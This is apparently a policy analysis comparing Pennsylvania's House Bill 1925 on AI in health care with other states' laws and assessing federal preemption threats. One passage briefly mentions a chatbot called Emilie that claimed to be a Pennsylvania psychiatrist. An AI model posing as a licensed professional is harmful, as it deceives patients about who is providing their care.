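California's SB 1120 requires an insurer's software to base its determination on the member's own medical history and circumstances, and not solely on a group dataset. Pennsylvania's bill, as introduced, copied this rule with few changes, but the House committee then made it weaker than California's.

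California's law is also broader. It forbids software to deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. This covers partial approvals, which a Pennsylvania insurer could argue need no human review. Its requirements also apply to any "algorithm, or other software tool", so an insurer cannot avoid them by arguing that a simple code-matching program like Cigna's PxDx is not AI.

Pennsylvania's bill would require more of insurers in other respects. They would have to notify members and doctors, document each review before a denial, and check their AI at least quarterly, while California requires only periodic checks. They also could not penalize a reviewer solely for overturning an AI-generated denial.

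The documentation rule is an advantage. Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, told KFF Health News that most of the state bills he had seen require a human to sign off on AI's decisions but don't specify what that means. Pennsylvania's reviewer would at least have to open the patient's records and document having done so.

A few other states' laws are similarly specific. Arizona's 2025 law requires a health care provider to independently review a claim or request before the insurer denies it, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026). PYMNTS's *States Expand Guardrails on AI Use in Health Insurance Decisions* reports that a Washington law that took effect in June 2026 requires reviewers to evaluate the member's clinical history, individual circumstances and doctor's recommendation.

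Some states also give their regulators access to more information than Pennsylvania's regulators would get from a one-sentence attestation. KFF reports that the Texas insurance commissioner can inspect an automated review system at any time. Starting in January 2027, Colorado will require reports to the state on the use of AI in utilization review.

Indiana and Illinois have targeted a different practice, downcoding, in which an insurer pays a doctor for a cheaper service than the one the doctor billed. Starting in 2028, Illinois will prohibit insurers from using AI to downcode claims. House Bill 1925 probably would not cover downcoding, because the practice usually cuts the doctor's payment without denying the patient's benefits.

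### What providers have to tell patients

Like California's AB 3030, Pennsylvania's rule on AI-written messages would apply to communications about a patient's clinical information and exempt administrative messages and those a human provider has reviewed. California's law covers only generative AI, but it is more specific about the disclaimer, which must appear at the start of a letter or email, throughout an online chat, and at both the beginning and the end of a recorded phone message. Pennsylvania would require a "clear and conspicuous" disclaimer and leave the other details to the Department of Health.

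Unlike AB 3030, House Bill 1925 would require hospitals to disclose, through its general notice, AI that works in the background, such as software that warns doctors of sepsis. Texas's SB 1188 comes closer to the Pennsylvania bill because it requires practitioners to tell patients when they use AI for diagnosis or treatment recommendations.

The Texas duty falls on the individual practitioner, so it covers a doctor who consults a chatbot on a personal phone. Pennsylvania's bill may not cover that case, because its duty falls on facilities. Under a second Texas law, in force since January 2026, patients must be told about the AI by the day treatment begins, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency.

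House Bill 1925 exempts note-taking software, whereas Rhode Island and Louisiana passed laws in 2026 that require providers to notify patients when AI records or documents a visit. This is the kind of AI that patients are most likely to encounter. A similar law would add less in Pennsylvania than in many states, because Pennsylvania's wiretap law already generally requires consent to a recording, but it would still add a requirement to tell patients that AI will write the notes.

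### Who makes the clinical decision?

House Bill 1925 leaves unclear whether a clinic may let software act without a clinician, a question that California's AB 1979 addresses. Gov. Gavin Newsom signed AB 1979 on 30 September 2026, the day the Pennsylvania House passed its bill. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) shows that the drafters had softened the April version by July. Facilities now need only take "reasonable steps" to ensure that a licensed professional can still exercise independent judgment. But they may not use AI to independently perform any clinical function that the law reserves for a licensed person, according to the bill's digest on CalMatters.

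An experiment in Utah shows why the difference matters. The state has let a company called Doctronic test AI that renews existing prescriptions. Under the plan Manatt Health describes, a physician checks the first 250 patients' renewals before they go to the pharmacy and reviews the next 1,000 patients' renewals afterward. Later, the company would review only a sample of 5% to 10% each month. In April, Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the program, but the state declined. Tanner reports that the program was still in its first phase in November.

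Under AB 1979, a California clinic could not adopt the later phases because state law allows only licensed people to prescribe. House Bill 1925 might not stop a Pennsylvania clinic from adopting them, but the state's licensing laws might.

Pennsylvania's protection for clinicians who disagree with AI has no equivalent in the California laws Newsom signed. Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), an essay on physician Azra Bihorac's website, reports that Newsom vetoed AB 2575 the same day he signed them. That bill would have protected clinicians who override decision-support software. California clinicians will therefore have a legal right to independent judgment but no specific protection from an employer who punishes them for using it.

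The vetoed California bill was more carefully drafted than Pennsylvania's because it stated that workers still had to meet the standard of care. A committee of the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026) had worried that the bill's wording might shield employees from professional accountability. The sponsors then added that statement and limited the ban to retaliation based "solely" on a worker's decision to override the software or rely on it. Pennsylvania's text has the word "solely" but not the statement about the standard of care. Adding it would make clear that a hospital can still discipline a doctor who carelessly ignores a sound warning.

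Unlike Pennsylvania's bill, California's SB 503 also requires developers of decision-support AI to give hospitals and other buyers a summary of the training data, an account of how they tested the system, and any known risks of bias. The law takes effect in January 2027. Reed Smith's *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care* notes that developers are generally unwilling to provide this information. Developers could easily send the documents they prepare for California to customers in Pennsylvania, but Pennsylvania's bill would not require them to.

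### Therapy and false licenses

In August 2025, Illinois went further than requiring disclosure. Its law lets therapists use AI for administrative work and some supporting tasks, but not to make therapeutic decisions or conduct therapy with a client. Companies may not offer AI therapy to the public unless a licensed professional provides it. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) also lists Colorado, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont, though their laws differ. Vermont, for example, lets mental health professionals prescribe or recommend software that works as a medical device.

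House Bill 1925 would let a therapist's office offer clients a chatbot that met the bill's rules on labels and responsible use. It would not cover companies that sell therapy apps directly to the public. The bill would therefore offer little protection from bad products, though it would allow good ones to help people who cannot find a therapist.

California's AB 489 would have fit the case of Emilie, the chatbot that claimed to be a Pennsylvania psychiatrist. Since January 2026, California has applied its bans on false professional titles to companies that develop or deploy AI, if the product or its advertising implies that a licensed person is providing the care. The state does not have to prove that the software practiced medicine. The committee's text of House Bill 1925 has no such rule. Six of the chatbot laws that states passed in 2026 bar chatbots from posing as mental health providers,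 Manatt Health reports, but broader bans covering every health profession failed that year, at least through July.

### Enforcement and early experience

Neither Pennsylvania's bill nor any of the six enacted laws in the table creates a private right to sue. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) found only one bill in California's latest group that creates such a right, a law on chatbots used by children. The fines vary more. Illinois can fine a violator up to $10,000 per violation, which is also the maximum for a willful violation under Pennsylvania's bill. Texas's SB 1188, which also governs health records, allows a fine of up to $250,000 for a single violation if an organization knowingly misuses patients' health information for profit. That is the most a Pennsylvania department could fine an organization in a year.

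Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law before it took effect, so the state's experience is better evidence of whether such laws survive than of whether they protect patients. The law required companies in many industries to use reasonable care to prevent AI from discriminating. The AI company xAI sued in April 2026, with support from the U.S. Justice Department, and a federal court halted enforcement that month. In May, the legislature replaced the law with a version that exempts most health care providers and insurers from most of its requirements and generally allows companies to notify consumers through a website posting.

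Colorado legislators retreated from a general AI law but added specific rules for health care, passing separate laws in 2026 on insurers' use of AI and on AI in psychotherapy. This gives some support to Pennsylvania's decision to write a health care bill.

A federal case is better evidence that a state could enforce a human-review rule. KFF describes a Labor Department lawsuit against a large company that processes claims for employers. The department alleged that the company automatically denied claims in bulk without judging whether each patient needed the care. The settlement created a fund to compensate patients for improper denials, while the fines in House Bill 1925 would not compensate patients. The case relied on ERISA's existing rules and did not necessarily involve AI, so a regulator does not always need an AI statute to act.

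The effect of the newer state laws will be difficult to measure because many insurers pledged in 2025 to have medical professionals review denials that involve clinical issues. If careless denials become rarer, the pledge may be part of the reason. The best comparison would use independent reviews of denied requests before and after a law took effect, in states with and without such a law.

### The cost of different rules in different states

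Brian Anderson, who heads an industry standards group called the Coalition for Health AI, told Tanner that technology companies facing "50 different regulatory frameworks" may decide that smaller states are "not worth it". Pennsylvania, with about 13 million people, is too large a market for most companies to abandon, but they are more likely to avoid a small state that copies its bill.

RISE complains on behalf of insurers that each state has its own disclosure formats, audit expectations and reporting calendars. House Bill 1925 would add to all three. An insurer that had already written notices for Utah and reports for Colorado would need another notice and a yearly attestation for Pennsylvania.

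The main duties are much the same across states. KFF finds that the state laws on coverage decisions share several themes, including human review of denials, attention to the individual patient, periodic checks and limits on the use of data. An insurer operating in California, Washington and Pennsylvania should satisfy the central rule in all three states if its reviewers read the patient's record, consider the doctor's recommendation and document their own decision before denying care. Checking the software quarterly should satisfy the states that require only periodic checks. Insurers are also used to complying with different state rules, since states have long regulated insurance separately.

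The reply is weaker when applied to care itself. Horowitz (2026) reports in *States are writing their own playbook* that states differ on chatbot disclosures, note-taking software and mental health. A telehealth company could offer an AI-assisted therapy service that is legal in Pennsylvania but illegal in Illinois, however careful its record-keeping. Most hospitals, however, treat patients in only one or two states, so these differences mainly burden telehealth companies and software developers.

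A state can reduce paperwork without weakening its protections. For example, Pennsylvania's departments could accept a notice or test report that an organization prepared for another state, if it contained the same information. A new bill could require them to do so.

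## Could federal action block a law like this?

Congress could block a law like House Bill 1925, but by early December 2026 it had not passed anything that would. President Trump has tried to restrain state AI laws without Congress. In an executive order, he directed federal agencies to sue states and withhold money from them. Lawsuits are unlikely to block most of a law about how hospitals and insurers use AI, but the threat of losing money could discourage legislators from passing one.

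### Three ways to stop a state law

An act of Congress is the surest way to block a law like this. Congress can preempt state AI rules expressly, or by passing a law that people cannot follow without breaking the state's rules. A federal agency can also preempt state law, but only with authority from Congress.

When the Justice Department sues, it has to persuade a judge that the state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with existing federal law, not just that the law is bad policy.

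Withholding federal money leaves the state law in force, but the state loses funding if it keeps the law. The state can accept the loss, repeal the law or challenge the funding condition in court. Unlike a lawsuit, the threat of losing money can also influence a state before it passes a law.

An executive order cannot block a state law by itself, because it is an instruction from the president to federal officials. As Bullock explains in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* (2025), Trump's order does not and could not preempt any state law. If House Bill 1925 were law, a Pennsylvania hospital could not cite the order as a reason to ignore the law.

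### What the order tells agencies to do

Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), on 11 December 2025. It gave the attorney general 30 days to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws, and the Commerce Department 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" ones. The list had to include laws that make AI models alter truthful outputs and laws that may force AI developers or "deployers" to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. Hospitals and insurers that use AI are deployers in the ordinary sense of the word.

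States on the list would lose access to certain federal broadband money, and other agencies would consider similar conditions on their grants. The order also directed the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain when its ban on deceptive business practices preempts state AI laws. It directed two White House advisers to draft a bill for Congress that would preempt conflicting state rules.

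That draft had to exempt state laws on child safety, most data center infrastructure and state governments' own use of AI. Health care is not among the exceptions, though the advisers could add topics. Bullock points out that the child safety exception limits only the proposal to Congress. The same is true of the other exceptions, so none of them restricts the lawsuits or the funding conditions.

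The White House has also said it would not target state laws that prevent fraud or protect consumers and children, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). Pennsylvania could argue that House Bill 1925 qualifies because it would treat every violation as a violation of the state's consumer protection law, but the White House's promise does not bind the administration.

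### Lawsuits

The Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's AI law on 24 April 2026. The Justice Department (2026) argued that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent unintentional differences in how their products affect groups such as races and sexes, and by exempting discrimination meant to increase diversity. This appears to have been the federal government's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order, according to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law*.

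LexisNexis' *Trump Administration's Challenge to CO's AI Law & More* (2026) notes that Colorado's law covered health care along with employment, housing and other fields, so a state law that applied to medical AI has faced a federal challenge. But the department's announcement mentioned mortgages, college admissions and hiring, and the department objected to the rules on discrimination, not to human review or to telling patients about AI.

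In June, ABC News reported no sign that the White House had carried out its threat to go to court. This is hard to reconcile with the Colorado case, unless ABC meant that the government had not started a lawsuit of its own. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* notes that the Justice Department's announcement did not mention the new task force.

The department then supported xAI in a second case, against Minnesota's ban on software that makes fake nude images of people. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reports that the department filed a statement of interest, which lets the government give its views without becoming a party. Minnesota's ban is not a health care law, but it does look like consumer protection, which suggests that Pennsylvania should not rely much on the White House's promise.

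In November the Justice Department created another AI task force, but its job is to coordinate criminal and civil enforcement involving AI, according to *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026).

### The agencies' slow progress

The Commerce Department missed its deadline of 11 March 2026 and had still not published its list in late April. This also postpones the FCC's deadline, because its 90 days to start work on a disclosure standard begin only when the list is published. More fundamentally, Congress gave the FCC authority over telecommunications, and Bullock reports that experts agree almost unanimously that this does not include AI.

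In July, months late, the FTC (2026) published a proposed statement arguing that a company may deceive consumers if it secretly distorts its AI's answers for ideological reasons, and that federal law preempts a state law that forces it to do so. Its main example was Colorado's law, which the legislature had already replaced. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, replied that obeying a consumer protection law is not deceptive and that the FTC has no authority to preempt state laws. Bullock had made a similar point before the FTC acted, adding that the commission had apparently never used its ban on deception this way.

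Even if the FTC's theory were right, it would hardly affect House Bill 1925, because the bill does not require AI developers' products to give particular answers. The FTC also generally lacks authority over nonprofits, which include many Pennsylvania hospitals.

### The threat to withhold money

The broadband money comes from BEAD, a $42.45 billion program Congress created in 2021. About $21 billion remained in September 2026 (Neenan, 2026, *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*). The order applies to "non-deployment" funds, which states would spend on something other than building networks. Pennsylvania's original share of the program was about $1.16 billion, but only the part left over after construction is at risk.

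The administration may not have the legal power to do this. According to Lawfare, the government's implicit theory is that the BEAD law lets officials judge whether a state's plan for the money serves the public interest, and that they could consider the state's AI laws in that judgment. The objection is that Congress distributed the money by formula to expand internet access. A rule about reading patients' records before denying a claim has no obvious effect on internet access.

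A recent case helps the states. In November 2025, a federal court in Rhode Island ruled that the Transportation Department could not make its grants conditional on help with immigration enforcement. But Bullock warns that a BEAD lawsuit would be harder to win, because the program's law exempts its decisions from some ordinary legal challenges and requires courts to defer heavily to the government.

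The threat of losing BEAD money can stop a state bill without anyone having to prove that the condition is lawful. Louisiana legislators halted several AI bills in 2026 after the White House raised that possibility, according to longform.social's *Louisiana AI Bills Halted After Trump White House Threatens BEAD Funding* (2026). Pennsylvania's new Democratic leaders have less political reason than Louisiana's Republicans to avoid a fight with Trump, although rural legislators in either party may want the money.

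States were still waiting for the rules in the fall. On 30 September, senators of both parties were pressing the administration to explain how states could use the funds, according to *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (Keith, 2026). States cannot easily write a law that avoids the penalty if they do not know which laws count as onerous.

The order's instruction about other grants applies only to discretionary grants. Medicaid is a mandatory program, so the order gives agencies no basis for cutting Pennsylvania's Medicaid funding over the bill's chapter on Medicaid plans.

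### The case for one national standard

Supporters of federal preemption argue that AI is a national product. The executive order argues that "50 discordant" state standards are especially hard on start-ups and that some states regulate companies outside their borders. It also describes AI as a race with foreign adversaries that the United States could lose by regulating too much.

Some Democrats accept part of this argument. Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released a draft Great American AI Act in June 2026. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) quotes an article in which the two lawmakers wrote that "risks created by AI don't stop at state lines." They added that companies build the most advanced systems in one state and people use them in all 50.

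This is a good argument for national rules on building a powerful AI model, because a developer cannot easily train a different one for each state. It is weaker for House Bill 1925, which regulates what happens in a Pennsylvania hospital or in an insurer's review of a Pennsylvania patient's care.

The draft act makes almost the same distinction. It would bar states for three years from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but would not affect state rules on how people deploy and use AI, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. Nearly all of House Bill 1925 would be unaffected. The most likely exception is the clause on discriminatory training data, if the state applied it to a hospital that trained its own model.

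The White House's own proposal, released on 20 March, is less clear. It asks Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens", according to Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws* (2026), and a company could claim that almost any regulation does so. The proposal only makes recommendations, so its wording would matter only if Congress adopted it.

A broad federal moratorium on state AI laws would be the main threat to the Pennsylvania bill. In 2025 the Senate almost unanimously rejected a ten-year ban on enforcing such laws, and Congress later left similar language out of its annual defense bill, according to McGuireWoods Consulting's *Executive Order Targets State AI Regulation Through Federal Preemption* (2026). According to a critique on the Senate Commerce Committee website, a moratorium would make medical licensing requirements "optional" for AI companies.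 If so, a moratorium could also have undermined Pennsylvania's case against Character.AI.

State legislators have lobbied against even the narrower proposal. More than 200 legislators from both parties and 42 states signed a letter asking Congress to reject any preemption of state AI laws, according to Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026). Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, which probably makes a broad moratorium less likely. Trahan's support for the draft suggests that a limited one could still pass.

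The same week it passed House Bill 1925, the Pennsylvania House passed a resolution urging the White House and the Justice Department to stop threatening to sue states or withhold money over AI laws, Chestnut Hill Local reports. All 103 Democrats and 28 Republicans voted for the resolution. Forty-one Republicans voted for the bill, so at least 13 of them did not vote for the resolution. The resolution has no legal force, but it shows that many of the bill's supporters knew about the threats and voted for the bill anyway.

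### Federal rules that already apply to medical AI

Existing federal rules leave most of the bill's subject to the states. The FDA regulates AI products that count as medical devices, but a 2016 law excludes some software that advises clinicians if they can independently review the basis for its advice. FDA guidance from January 2026 loosened the agency's interpretation of that exclusion. In August, the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI that suggests closer scrutiny of tools that act more autonomously, but Horowitz reports that it is too early to know what rules will follow.

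Federal law bars states from adding their own safety or effectiveness requirements to those the FDA has set for a device. The Supreme Court applied this rule strictly in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), to a device that had gone through the FDA's most demanding review. It applied the rule less strictly in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), to a device the FDA had cleared because it resembled an existing product, which is how most AI devices reach the market. Under either decision, a state should be allowed to require hospitals to tell patients about AI or check how their own staff use it, but requiring hospitals to revise a device every quarter might be blocked.

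The state could not apply the bill to Medicare Advantage plans, so the bill does not conflict with their federal rules. Since 2024, those rules have required the plans to consider each patient's circumstances, even when an algorithm assists. Medicare officials proposed rules specifically for AI in November 2024 but left them out of the final version in April 2025.

A federal rule on "patient care decision support tools" overlaps more with the bill. Since May 2025, hospitals, insurers and others that receive federal health funds have had to make reasonable efforts to find tools that use factors such as race, sex or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. The law behind the rule lets states protect patients further. But an April 2025 executive order directed agencies to give low priority to cases of unintentional discrimination, so federal enforcement may be weak. The bill's yearly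 attestation would give hospitals another reason to find these tools and reduce the risk.

HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, overrides contrary state laws unless they protect patients more. House Bill 1925 allows any use of patient data that federal law authorizes, so a conflict is unlikely.

### Which parts are most exposed?

The rules on fairness are the most likely political target because they most resemble what the administration attacked in Colorado. Their main clause forbids only discrimination that is already unlawful. Colorado's law was also limited to "unlawful" discrimination, as Bullock pointed out in its defense, but the Justice Department still challenged it. The undefined duty to apply AI "fairly and equitably" is more vulnerable to attack, and removing it would take little protection away from patients.

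Disclosure is the other part that the executive order singles out. The First Amendment limits what a state can force a business to say, but the Supreme Court has generally allowed states to require plain facts about a service. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Court ruled against California's required notices at pregnancy centers but said it was not questioning purely factual and uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products. A notice that a clinic uses AI fits that description well. The introduced bill also required detailed filings on algorithms. Those would have been easier to challenge, so the committee made the bill legally safer by removing them.

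An argument based on interstate commerce would probably fail. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court was reluctant to strike down state laws that do not favor local businesses over out-of-state ones, and House Bill 1925 treats both alike.

The bill's rules for clinicians rest on the states' long-standing power over medical practice. States license doctors and decide what they may do. Federal medical device law bars the FDA from interfering with a doctor's choice to use a legally marketed device for a patient. A rule that protects a doctor who disagrees with software does not change the software or stop anyone from selling it.

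The requirement for human review of insurance denials is the most secure part of the bill. Under the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945, a federal law overrides state regulation of the business of insurance only if that federal law specifically concerns insurance. The act also keeps the FTC's ban on deception from applying where a state already regulates insurers, and it mostly protects state insurance laws from claims that they burden interstate commerce.

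A challenger could cite *Union Labor Life Insurance Co. v. Pireno* (1982), in which the Court held that an insurer's use of a committee to judge chiropractors' treatments was not part of the "business of insurance". But that case concerned an antitrust exemption, and the Court has since read the protection for state regulation more broadly. To override Pennsylvania's human-review rule with any certainty, Congress would have to pass a law that mentions insurance.
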